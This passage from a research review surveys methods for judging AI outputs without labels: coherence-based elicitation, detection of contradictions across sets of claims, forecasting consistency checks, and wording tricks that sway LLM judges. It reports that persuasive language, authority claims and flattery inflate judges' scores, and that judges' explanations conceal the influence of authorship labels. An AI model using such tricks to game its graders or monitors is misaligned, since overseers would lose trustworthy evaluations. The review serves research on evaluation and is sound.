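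The search may find a concept even if nobody names one. A commenter on the LessWrong announcement of the method, *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, ran a version of the method on everyday moral dilemmas and had the system describe the pattern in its labels. The labels separated restraint and self-care from assertive risk-taking for a moral end. This may be a sensible way to sort dilemmas, but it doesn't show which choice is right.

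### Simpler methods do nearly as well

Mutual predictability may not be the main reason ICM works. Shrivastava and colleagues enforced the same consistency rules as ICM but combined them with bootstrapping, in which the model labels some examples, those labels go into the prompt as if they were correct, and the model then labels more examples. Fine-tuning on labels from this simple combination closed 91–99% of the gap between an untrained model and one trained on correct labels. Even examples with random labels helped a lot, presumably because they showed the model what the task was.

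With the original ICM code, label accuracy on the helpfulness data rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Knowing when to stop at the peak would have required correct labels.

When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, accuracy rose by roughly 10 points with correct labels. The simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to near chance. The researchers suggest that large training sets add something new to the model, whereas small ones mainly bring out what is already there. They did not test ICM at that size.

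### A theory of why coherence helps

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain these methods as a form of regularisation, a penalty on complicated solutions that keeps a model from fitting accidents in a small sample. For a set of answers $a_1, \dots, a_n$, they define coherence as

$$\chi = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(a_i \mid a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

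This resembles mutual predictability, except that the model predicts each answer only from the answers before it. $-\chi$ is approximately the number of bits needed to store the answers if the model is used to compress them. A set of 1,000 correct answers takes 14.5 bits if the model gives each one a probability of 0.99, and 152 bits if it gives each one 0.9.

Suppose people have checked $N$ of the answers, chosen at random. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with probability $1 - \delta$, the accuracy on the checked answers differs from the accuracy on all of them by at most

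$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

With 500 checked answers and $\delta = 0.05$, the maximum gap is about 19 percentage points for the 14.5-bit set and 56 points for the 152-bit set. A more coherent set therefore has a tighter guarantee, though even a 19-point bound is loose.

The guarantee still involves $N$ checked answers, while ICM uses none. Qiu and colleagues reply that pretraining already supplied the supervision, because the training text contained much information about which answers are correct. They conjecture, but have not proved, that maximising coherence alone can then give the same result as combining it with labels.

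The theory's main assumption is that the pretrained model's probabilities are close to those of the process that produces correct answers. Qiu and colleagues prove that a lower bound on accuracy improves as the two get closer, and they argue that a pretrained model is the best approximation available. They acknowledge that the result concerns rare worst cases and that they have not compared coherence with other kinds of regularisation. A more basic problem is that pretraining approximates what people write, which does not always match what is true, as the evidence on misconceptions and reporting bias showed. The assumption is therefore weakest on questions where many writers make the same mistake.

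Optimising for coherence for too long can also reduce accuracy. When Qiu and colleagues had a small Llama model revise its answers to 100 school maths problems for 40 rounds, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. If each run had stopped at its best round, the average would have been 45.9%. Some of that difference is luck, because picking the best of 40 noisy results inflates the score, but they also saw runs settle on coherent answers that were less accurate. They recommend stopping early, which again requires some way to measure accuracy.

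### Why coherence needs an anchor

A set of statements can be coherent but false. For example, "The Earth stands still", "The Sun goes round the Earth once a day" and "At sunrise, the Sun comes into view on its way round" could all be true together, and each makes the others easier to predict. Comparing them with each other cannot reveal the mistake. Finding it requires evidence from outside the set, such as an observation or a reliable label.

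ICM uses no labels, but other information constrains its answers. People describe the concept in the prompt and write the consistency rules, and the pretrained model supplies knowledge of the world. Qiu and colleagues argue that this knowledge rules out most conspiracy theories, because those theories conflict with so much of the training text. They leave open whether it is enough to identify a single best set of answers. The argument also works better against a fringe theory than against an error that most writers share.

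Falsehoods sometimes fit together less well than truths. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest solutions to applied maths problems and others that were meant to be wrong but convincing. Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, gave the deceptive solutions higher summed log-probabilities. But when the researchers measured how much related solutions raised each other's probability, the honest ones scored higher. GPT-5 had not been trained against this measure, and a model trained against it might learn to write falsehoods that support each other.

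### When something else is more salient than truth

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the anchor is weak. They used bootstrapping in place of ICM because it had produced similarly accurate labels with much less compute. They also tested contrast-consistent search and several other probes and prompts.

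In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B had to decide which of two solutions to a school maths problem was correct. Canavan and colleagues changed the problems in one of three ways, choosing the favoured or altered solution at random so that the change said nothing about correctness:

| Change | Typical effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| A line saying that a professor gave the same answer as one solution | Most methods lost more than 10 points |
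| Extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops in one solution | Most methods stayed within 5 points |
| One solution rewritten in the past or future tense | Most methods stayed within 2 points |

Although the mathematics was the same throughout, the labels partly followed the professor's agreement instead of correctness. Punctuation and tense affected the labels less, probably because the model represents them less prominently. A developer could easily remove an invented professor, but real text has salient features that nobody inserted. With a prompt about whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. On comments from news sites, most methods' labels matched toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt was about explicitness.

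### Unbalanced data and questions without answers

Standard tests usually contain similar numbers of right and wrong examples, but a judge looking for rare errors will see mostly right ones. Canavan and colleagues simulated this with sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one more than 75% of the time (guessing would give 50%).

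The results on maths were less predictable. Contrast-consistent search did much worse when every training solution was correct than when the set was balanced. This makes sense because the method first subtracts the average hidden state of all the texts ending in "True". If those texts are all true, the subtraction should remove the difference the probe needs. By the same reasoning, the method should also fail when every solution is wrong, but it then did at least as well as with a balanced set.

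Another test mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. These opinions have no agreed correct answer, so a good judge should give them middling scores. Canavan and colleagues measured this by comparing the spread of the maths scores, $G$, with the spread of an equal mixture, $X$, of maths and political scores:

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

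The result is 50% if the judge scores both kinds of statement the same way and approaches 100% if the political scores cluster in the middle. Every method without labels for the task scored below 60%, including some that ranked maths solutions well. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account of the work, Canavan and colleagues report that bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. Those labels are coherent, and someone with liberal politics might not notice anything wrong.

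### Partial help from ensembles and easy tasks

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways to make the methods more reliable. One was an ensemble, which combines the scores of many probes in the hope that some of them track the right concept. One kind of ensemble tracked factual accuracy rather than political leaning on the political statements, but it failed to separate explicitness from toxicity on the news comments.

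The other approach uses labels from an easier task. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to the harder tasks, either alone or combined with methods that need no labels. The combinations sometimes helped, but none worked reliably across the tests. On the computer commands, the probe alone ranked safe sequences above malicious ones 87% of the time with Llama 3.1 70B. The shortage of malicious examples could not affect it because it never trained on the commands. With the 8B model, its score was only 67%, while contrast-consistent search reached about 75% on balanced data. Labels from an easy task can therefore work well for one model and poorly for another, and finding out which requires some labels from the harder task.

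## Can a judge find contradictions spread over several statements?

A judge can find contradictions spread over several statements if it reads them together. Checking one or two at a time is not enough, because three statements can conflict even when every two of them agree. On short artificial sets, the best judges tell consistent from inconsistent almost perfectly, but results are much weaker on text that wasn't built from rules. This section covers judging whether a finished set of statements fits together, whereas the previous section used coherence to create training labels.

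### Conflicts that no pair contains

Song, Son and Lee (2025), in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, give this example:

1. Either the train arrives at 8 AM or it arrives at 9 AM.
2. The train does not arrive at 8 AM.
3. The train does not arrive at 9 AM.

Statements 1 and 2 are both true if the train comes at 9, statements 1 and 3 if it comes at 8, and statements 2 and 3 if it comes at noon. The three statements cannot all be true, so the set is inconsistent. Each statement is ordinary on its own, so a judge that scores single sentences has no contradiction to find. A judge that compares pairs should call every pair consistent. Making this judge more accurate would not help it find the contradiction, because its verdicts on the pairs are already correct.

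To say where the conflict in an inconsistent set lies, He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, use the *minimal unsatisfiable subset*. This is a group $U$ that is inconsistent but becomes consistent if any one statement leaves it:

$$U \text{ inconsistent}, \qquad U \setminus \{u\} \text{ consistent for every } u \in U$$

The three train statements are such a group. Adding 17 remarks about the weather would leave the set inconsistent because of the same three statements.

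A group of statements that contradict each other only when taken together can be any size. Suppose each claim about a row of lamps says that a lamp is in the same state as the one before it, or in the opposite state, and a final claim says that the last lamp matches the first. The set is consistent only if the number of "opposite" claims is even. Changing one word in one claim can therefore make a consistent set inconsistent, and removing any claim from an inconsistent set makes the rest consistent. He and colleagues use a version of this puzzle to show that no method limited to small groups can catch every conflict. Checking every group is impractical because 20 statements have over a million subsets.

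### Scoring one statement after another

A language model can measure how much one statement changes the probability of another. The score is the log-probability of $B$ after $A$, minus the log-probability of $B$ alone:

$$\Delta = \log P(B \mid A) - \log P(B)$$

Writers seldom contradict themselves within a few sentences, so a good model should assign a contradictory continuation a lower probability than a compatible one. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "I have two cats", which can naturally be followed by "One is orange" but not by "I don't have a cat".

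A low $\Delta$ can also mean that the writer has changed the subject. *Topical Segmentation of Spoken Narratives* (2022) uses the same quantity to divide the testimonies of Holocaust survivors into topics, placing boundaries where a sentence gains least from the one before it. Contradictions, by contrast, usually stay on the subject, which raises their score. Here are some invented numbers for "I don't have a cat":

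| Text before it | Log-probability | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −14 | 0 |
| "Interest rates rose again." | −15 | −1 |
| "I have two cats." | −11 | +3 |
| "I have two dogs." | −9 | +5 |

The contradiction scores higher than the harmless change of subject because "cats" makes "cat" more likely. As in the museum example, a fair comparison uses a version on nearly the same topic, here the one about dogs.

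In theory, writers also avoid saying what they have already implied, so "I have a cat" should be improbable after "I have two cats". Merrill and colleagues tested whether sentence probabilities could therefore reveal which sentences follow logically from others. They could, well above chance, but on the broad test sets implied sentences tended to be *more* probable, the opposite of the prediction. People do repeat themselves, and in six collections of text, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed logically from the five before them. The main tests grouped contradictions with unrelated sentences, so they don't show how well probability-based scores find contradictions in particular.

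For the train, the score has to include both earlier statements:

$$\log P(s_3 \mid s_1, s_2) - \log P(s_3 \mid s_2)$$

This measures the effect of the "either/or" sentence on the last sentence. The effect should be negative, but the "either/or" sentence also mentions 9 AM, which raises it.

### How false alarms add up

Comparing every pair has a practical problem even when all the conflicts are between two statements. A set of $n$ statements has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 20 statements make 190. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1% of consistent pairs, its errors are independent, and one flagged pair is enough to reject the set. The chance of rejecting a consistent set is then

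$$1 - 0.99^{190} \approx 0.85$$

With 30 statements, which form 435 pairs, the chance of at least one false alarm is almost 99%. To keep that chance down to 5% for 20 statements, the judge could wrongly flag only about one pair in 3,700. The errors are probably not independent, because a judge that misreads one statement may get several of its 19 pairs wrong. That would concentrate the errors in fewer sets and lower the 85% chance of a false alarm for 20 statements, but by an unknown amount.

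One remedy is to count a set of statements as consistent even if some pairs are flagged as contradictory. Song and colleagues tried this with their trained pairwise judges, and accuracy was highest when they allowed roughly 20% to 40% of pairs to be flagged. But a single real contradiction between two of 20 statements affects only one of 190 pairs, or about 0.5%, so a judge that tolerant would miss it.

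False alarms also become more common as sets grow when the model reads the whole set at once. On one of Song and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o wrongly flagged 26% of consistent sets. When the researchers merged two, three or four consistent sets into one, it wrongly flagged 54%, 65% and 71%. If each of four sets independently had a 26% chance of causing a false alarm, the expected rate would be 70%, close to the observed 71%. The rate for OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers, rose from 1.5% for one set to 8% for four.

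### The Set-Consistency Energy Network

Song and colleagues trained a small model for this task, the Set-Consistency Energy Network. It joins the statements in random order, passes them through the pretrained model RoBERTa, and outputs one number, called the energy. Low energy means consistent. Training compares a consistent set $S_C$ with an inconsistent one $S_I$ using a margin loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\bigl(0,\; E(S_C) - E(S_I) + \alpha\bigr)$$

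The loss is zero when the inconsistent set's energy is higher than the consistent set's by at least the margin $\alpha$. If $\alpha = 1$ and the energies are 0.3 for the consistent set and 0.8 for the inconsistent one, the loss is 0.5. Raising the inconsistent set's energy to 1.3 brings the loss to zero. The loss depends only on the difference between the two energies, so the threshold for calling a set consistent comes from separate labelled examples.

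The researchers also merged sets, which gave them eight comparisons to train on. In this table, C is a consistent set, I is an inconsistent one, and two letters mean a merged set:

| Should have lower energy | Should have higher energy |
|---|---|
| C | I, CI, II |
| CC | I, CI, II |
| CI | I |
| I | II |

In logic, a set of statements is either consistent or not, but the last two rows train the network to treat a contradiction surrounded by harmless statements as milder than the same contradiction alone. This helps it rank sets by how much is wrong with them, but it could also push a single contradiction in a long document below the threshold. In the tests, the network was 93–94% accurate on sets with one inconsistent part and three consistent parts, its lowest accuracy for any kind of inconsistent set.

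Song and colleagues built two datasets:

- Set-LConVQA contains questions and answers about pictures, without the pictures. A consistent set might say that a desk is brown and not pink. Changing one answer, so that the desk is also pink, makes the set inconsistent, so there is always a pair that conflicts.
- Set-SNLI starts with pairs of sentences from an existing collection, such as "A couple walk hand in hand down a street" and "A couple is walking together". GPT-4o-mini wrote their negations, and logical templates combined the pieces into sets. Some of these sets have conflicts that no pair contains.

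Sets contain about three and a half statements on average. Set-LConVQA has 6,754 training sets and Set-SNLI has 6,225, and the tests merge up to four sets at a time. The table gives macro-F1 scores, and a program that always answers "inconsistent" scores 0.416. The trained models learned from both datasets, while GPT-4o and o3-mini had five worked examples in the prompt.

| Judge | Set-LConVQA, by pairs | Set-LConVQA, whole set | Set-SNLI, by pairs | Set-SNLI, whole set |
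|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.566 | 0.926 | 0.493 | 0.710 |
| o3-mini | 0.908 | 0.974 | 0.655 | 0.919 |
| Ordinary trained classifier | 0.607 | 0.913 | 0.556 | 0.967 |
| Energy network | 0.440 | 0.969 | 0.534 | 0.941 |

Every judge did better when it saw the whole set of statements than when it compared them in pairs. This was true even on Set-LConVQA, where comparing pairs can find every conflict, because pairwise checking also raised false alarms. The energy network beat GPT-4o, did about as well as o3-mini, and had no clear advantage over an ordinary classifier built on the same RoBERTa model.

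The network's advantage was in finding which statements caused the contradiction. It removes each statement in turn, recomputes the energy, and discards the one whose removal lowers the energy most, repeating this until it judges the set consistent. Song and colleagues tested this on Set-LConVQA sets of at least four statements, where removing exactly one statement restores consistency, and on mergers of such sets. The network identified exactly the right statements 92% of the time, compared with 78% for the classifier, 73% for GPT-4o and 71% for o3-mini. o3-mini found nearly all the inconsistent statements but wrongly flagged many others. The test counts a statement as inconsistent when it disagrees with the others, so in real text this procedure could discard the only true statement.

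### How far labels made by rules carry

The rules determined each label in advance, so nobody had to label thousands of sets by hand. But a network can learn patterns specific to these rules instead of consistency in general. In Set-SNLI, the same 51 templates produce both the training and test sets. When the energy network trained on one dataset alone, it scored above 0.98 on that dataset but only 0.432 or 0.508 on the other, little better than always answering "inconsistent". Adding 200 examples from the new dataset raised the score to 0.727 for Set-SNLI and 0.914 for Set-LConVQA, so the network needs examples from a new dataset to adapt to it, but fairly few.

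The labels can also be wrong. The instructions for writing negations give "No school is not hosting an event" as the negation of "A school is hosting an event", although it means that every school is hosting one. Merging two consistent sets assumes that they stay consistent together, but if they describe different pictures, one may mention a brown desk and the other a white one.

A harder test used GPT-4o's answers to groups of related questions about cause and effect, such as how more or less water on the ground would affect the water cycle. GPT-4o answered each question separately, and its answers were consistent in 51% of the groups. The energy network correctly classified 68.7% of the groups as consistent or inconsistent, while GPT-4o got 59.9% right when it checked its own answers. The network caught only 55% of the inconsistent groups. These answers still follow a fixed format, so ordinary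 prose could be harder to check.

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that about 3.3% of the facts in Wikipedia conflict with other information there, and warns that artificial datasets often miss such naturally occurring conflicts. Templates also miss conflicts that depend on everyday knowledge, like the one in the museum passage. To find a contradiction, a judge must also search for the conflicting statement, which may be in a different article.

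### Noticing a conflict and finding it

General-purpose models need no training sets, but they don't reliably notice contradictions. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025), models read contradictory descriptions of where things were and could either infer a position or point out the contradiction. GPT-4o pointed it out 15% of the time. Reasoning models did so more often, but their rates ranged from 58% for DeepSeek-R1 to 91% for o1-mini and 99% for o4-mini. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested open-weight models on chains of premises, some of them contradictory. Five instruction-tuned models never noticed a contradiction. The reasoning models did better but were still unreliable.

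A judge that notices a conflict may not be able to tell which claims cause it. He et al. gave models about 30 claims and asked for the largest consistent subset. The models often discarded far too many claims. On VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia edits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept only 62% of the claims it should have kept.

Their alternative, QXR, asks the model many smaller questions. It starts with an inconsistent set of claims and splits it in two. If one half is inconsistent, the search continues there. If both halves are consistent, the conflict must involve claims from both, so QXR keeps one half as background while it narrows down the other. Once it has found the conflicting groups, it removes a small set of claims that includes at least one from each group. With a perfect judge, finding a conflict among three of 30 claims takes on the order of 15 questions. Checking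 every pair would take 435 and still miss the conflict.

With QXR, Sonnet 4.5 kept 96% of the valid VitaminC claims, and the share kept by Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 57% to 97%. On a second dataset, Opus 4.6 did slightly better without QXR. All the planted VitaminC conflicts are between two claims, so the gain there shows that locating conflicts helps, but not that a judge can find conflicts spread over several claims, like the one in the train example.

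Another approach uses a conventional program to check the logic. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) describes a system that extracts what each of a model's answers commits it to, uses a solver to check whether all the commitments can be true together, and revises the answers when they can't. On 390 reasoning problems, this raised a measure of consistency across each set of answers from 0.56 to 0.94. The solver can check long chains of statements reliably, but only for the commitments that the extraction step gives it.

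### Forecasts and other answers nobody can check yet

Consistency checks are especially useful when the correct answer is unknown. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed testing models on related questions whose answers must obey a known rule. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. Like any contradiction, a violation shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one.

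In 11% of cases, GPT-4's forecasts seriously violated the rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1. In 59%, they seriously violated a rule about conditional probabilities. Similar checks found contradictions outside forecasting. A strong chess program sometimes gave very different evaluations to a position and its mirror image. For 78 of 1,560 defendants, GPT-3.5 denied bail but granted it when the same defendant had a worse criminal record.

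Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended this to ten rules, including:

| Relation between the events | What the probabilities must satisfy |
|---|---|
| $B$ is the negation of $A$ | $P(A) + P(B) = 1$ |
| $A$ implies $B$ | $P(A) \le P(B)$ |
| $B$ might follow $A$ | $P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B)$ |

They measure a violation by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a forecaster gives an event probability $p$ and its negation $q$, the guaranteed profit is

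$$V = -2\log\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\right)$$

If a model gives a statement a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6, the sum is 0.1 away from the correct total of 1, and $V$ is about 0.01, the limit used for passing. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 are also off by 0.1, but $V$ is about 0.057 because the same error matters more near certainty. o1-mini exceeded the limit on more than half of its negation pairs.

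More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if not), so lower scores are better. The correlation between this score and violations of the conditional-probability rule was 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For the negation rule, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so the relationship depends heavily on the rule. Part of the correlation may arise because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

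Passing these checks is weak evidence that a judge is accurate. A judge that always answers 50% satisfies the negation rule perfectly, a problem that contrast-consistent search shares. Vera's scores of 0.80 and 0.28 for the two claims about a triangle's diagonal also pass, with a $V$ of about 0.009, even though the false claim got the higher score.

Forcing forecasts to obey the rules does not necessarily make them more accurate either. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts to remove violations of one rule, they saw no reliable improvement in accuracy or on the other rules. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training on real outcomes reduced betting violations by 15% overall but made consistency on negation worse.

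*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) uses an election to explain why contradictory forecasts are hard to fix. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1 point and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5. Setting both to 45% removes the contradiction, but it makes the first forecast worse if 40% was right. The numbers alone are not enough to tell which forecast to change, but the reasons behind them might help.

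They therefore had GPT-5.1 forecast groups of related questions and trained a smaller Qwen model to revise each forecast after reading the whole group's forecasts and reasoning. On 1,587 questions, this was the change in each measure, where negative is better:

| Method | Brier score | Violations of nesting (as in the election) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |
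| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent numbers | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without training for the task | +4.0% | −100% |

The forecasts in the bottom row are perfectly consistent but less accurate than the originals. Without the written reasoning, the trained model improved the Brier score by only 2.7%, so most of its benefit came from the reasoning rather than the numbers.

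### Where exact rules still need a judge

Arithmetic can show whether two probabilities add up to 1, but not whether two questions are opposites. "Will Trump be elected president?" and "Will someone other than Trump be elected?" aren't exact opposites, because the answer to both is no if the election never takes place. Their probabilities can therefore add up to less than 1 without being inconsistent, and a checker that treated the questions as opposites would wrongly report an error.

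The same rule applies to the three statements about the train. At least one of them must be false, so their probabilities can add up to at most 2, and a judge that gives each one 0.9, for a total of 2.7, breaks the rule. But a person or program has to recognise that the three statements conflict before the rule can be used.

For this reason, both forecasting projects used language models to write the related questions and to check them. In Yuan and colleagues' test data, the judge rejected 35 of 404 groups that were meant to list every possible outcome exactly once. The researchers examined 50 approved groups for each of three kinds of relation and found no mistakes. If a share $p$ of approved groups were bad, the chance of finding none in 50 would be $(1-p)^{50}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 5.8%. So as many as one in 17 approved groups of each kind could still be bad. That matters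 little for an average over many questions, but more if each violation is treated as proof of an error.

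## Which wording raises a score without changing the content?

In controlled tests, formatting, padding, emotional tone, invented citations, and claims that an expert or a majority agrees have all changed judges' assessments. Padding raises scores from some judges and lowers them from others, and a citation can lower a judge's rating of an answer. Many of these edits move the score without reversing the verdict, but some reverse verdicts that the judge gave with high confidence.

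To isolate the effect of wording, researchers compare versions of a text that are meant to say the same thing. They also have to allow for judges that give different verdicts on identical prompts. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, did this by sending every original prompt twice. If a share CR of verdicts stays the same when the prompt is repeated, and a share RR stays the same when the wording changes, the effect of the wording is

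$$E = \mathrm{CR} - \mathrm{RR}$$

If a judge repeats 97% of its verdicts on identical prompts but only 80% after a change of wording, the effect of the wording is 17 percentage points. Lukassen and colleagues called a judge biased if this effect was clearly above 5 points.

The researchers asked 15 judges to choose the better of two responses. Seven were language models, five of them from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The other eight were decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text, much as Vera does. The researchers tested citations, padding and tone on both the better and the worse response. If citations appeared only in the worse response, a judge biased against them would look accurate.

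### Length and formatting

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested length and formatting separately. The length test paired each answer with a version about 2.8 times as long that elaborated on the same facts. The formatting test paired plain prose with the same content in Markdown, a simple code for headings, bold text and bullet points. An unbiased judge should call every pair a tie. The table gives the share of verdicts for the padded or formatted version minus the share for the other version, so 0 means no preference.

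| Judge | Padded over short | Markdown over prose |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Two people compared 30 of the formatting pairs and chose Markdown 57% of the time. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, but the other four judges chose it 73–97% of the time, a much stronger preference than the two people showed. Two people are too few to measure human taste well.

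Newer judges seem to penalise padding. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded it, but all five language models from 2026 penalised it, often enough to count as biased when the better response was padded. The common belief that judges favour long answers may be out of date, at least for direct comparisons.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) also tested jargon and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to add one of these features, then rewrote the result to remove it. Because both versions had been rewritten, any side effects of rewriting should largely cancel out. On 100 pairs for each feature, four reward models disagreed with the majority of three human raters more than half the time on average. The models favoured jargon and broad, unspecific claims much more than people did.

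### Fluency, tone and rhetoric

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that the judge M-Prometheus-14B had only a weak tendency to prefer more fluent text, measured by lower perplexity, when it compared answers in different languages. The correlation between its preference and the difference in log perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounts for roughly 9–16% of the variation. At the same perplexity difference, the judge was more inclined to choose an English answer if the competing answer was in Chinese than if it was in English, so language affected its choice beyond how expected the words were.

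A confident tone can raise a text's score. AI reviewers scored confident versions of the research papers in the first section higher than hedged ones. But an emotional tone can lower the score, as Lukassen and colleagues found using cheerful, sad, angry and fearful rewrites of answers to maths and science questions. The rewrites kept the same conclusion and about the same length. When the better answer had one of these tones, the accuracy of a typical decision model fell from 99% to 42%. The accuracy of the language models from 2026, averaged over the tests of padding and tone, also fell, from 94–98% to 77–84%.

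Both responses to each question reached the correct result, and the "better" one was only clearer and more coherent, so these figures do not mean that the judges accepted false answers. An angry rewrite may have made the better response less clear, in which case part of the change was reasonable.

Maths solutions allow a cleaner test because persuasive wording cannot make a wrong solution right. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive language to solutions from six sets of problems without changing the mathematics. All 14 judges were susceptible, and they frequently gave inflated scores to incorrect solutions.

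### Citations, experts and majorities

Lukassen and colleagues found that adding a citation to a response lowered its score. They added an invented book, web address or quotation to one of the two responses. The typical decision model was right 66% of the time without a citation, 81% when the citation was on the worse response, and 41% when it was on the better one. Accuracy rose to 81% because the model avoided the citation, not because it judged the responses better. The language models from 2026 also avoided better responses that had a citation.

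*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) combined true and false claims with real and invented citations. It measured errors in seven models' answers, not judges' scores. An invented citation raised the error rate on true claims by 3 to 22 percentage points, so models sometimes rejected facts they would otherwise have accepted. On false claims, it made three models more accurate and three less accurate. Some models may therefore treat a citation as a reason to believe a claim, while others treat the same citation as a reason to doubt it. The journal's prestige hardly mattered.

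Saying who wrote an answer has a more predictable effect. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges most favoured responses labelled as written by an expert, then by a human, then by a language model, then by an unknown author. Their written explanations almost never mentioned the label, so someone who checked only the explanations would miss the effect.

Claims about what other people think have become less effective against language models. Lukassen and colleagues added a sentence saying that 60–90% of people preferred the worse response, which biased five of the eight decision models but none of the language models from 2026. Agreeing with the user may be more effective. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared neutral answers with flattering ones that agreed with the user's opinion. Three language-model judges chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it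 about 50% of the time.

### When a shift reverses a verdict

Suppose rewording a statement adds a fixed amount $\delta$ to its logit, so that its score becomes $\sigma(z + \delta)$. With a threshold of 0.5, a statement that scored 0.4 needs a $\delta$ of about 0.4 to be accepted, while one that scored 0.1 needs about 2.2. A small $\delta$ can therefore reverse a decision only if the original score was close to the threshold.

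For most kinds of wording, the decision models generally changed uncertain verdicts more often than confident ones. Lukassen and colleagues found that 30% of the verdicts with a probability below 0.6 changed, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. But an emotional tone, or a citation on the better response, could reverse even confident verdicts. A developer who sends only uncertain cases to a human reviewer would miss those reversals.

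Citations, tone, claimed majorities and the order of the responses also moved the typical decision model's probability by more than 0.1 without changing its verdict. This happened on 19–24% of prompts, about as often as the verdict changed. Such shifts do harm when the probability serves as a reward, because training responds to every increase, but not when only the verdict is used.

How often wording reverses a model's decision can vary widely by subject. Across 11 models, *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) found that signs of authority reversed 5.8% of decisions on average and the framing of the case reversed 5.0%. In finance, an analyst's credentials reversed 22.6% of investment recommendations and framing reversed 20.4%. Both rates were close to zero in education and customer service.

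A judge can reverse its verdict even when it has access to the evidence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two judges that checked whether an AI agent had moved a database correctly. Both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but one had also received a false warning from a supposed expert. That judge failed the work, scoring it 0.70 instead of 0.99. This single case shows that such a reversal can happen, but not how often.

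People can also exploit these effects. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) found that style edits alone raised scores in over 65% of cases, and that weaknesses differed between judges.

### Claims that change meaning but keep their words

A judge can also react too little to wording. In *AdvERSEM*, Dhole, Chandradevan and Agichtein (2025) looked for abstract patterns of claim that judges get wrong when deciding whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. They had GPT-4o turn each claim into a graph of who did what to whom, change one part, and turn the graph back into a sentence. The graph leaves out most grammatical detail, so the same kind of change can apply to claims about any subject.

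The table gives the range of accuracy for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, none of which had further training for the task. Guessing would give 50%.

| Change to the claim | Effect on the correct verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a background topic | None | 85–90% |
| Adds a vague source | None | 74–80% |
| Adds a phrase about doubt | None | 80–90% |
| Adds a phrase about doubt | Reversed | 45–60% |
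| Adds a word like "barely" | Reversed | 50–70% |

Putting "People don't doubt that" before a claim leaves its meaning roughly unchanged, while "The general public doubts that" is meant to reverse it. The judges handled the first kind of phrase well but did little better than guessing on the second. One explanation is that they gave too much weight to the words a claim shares with the evidence, and a reversed claim still shares nearly all of them.

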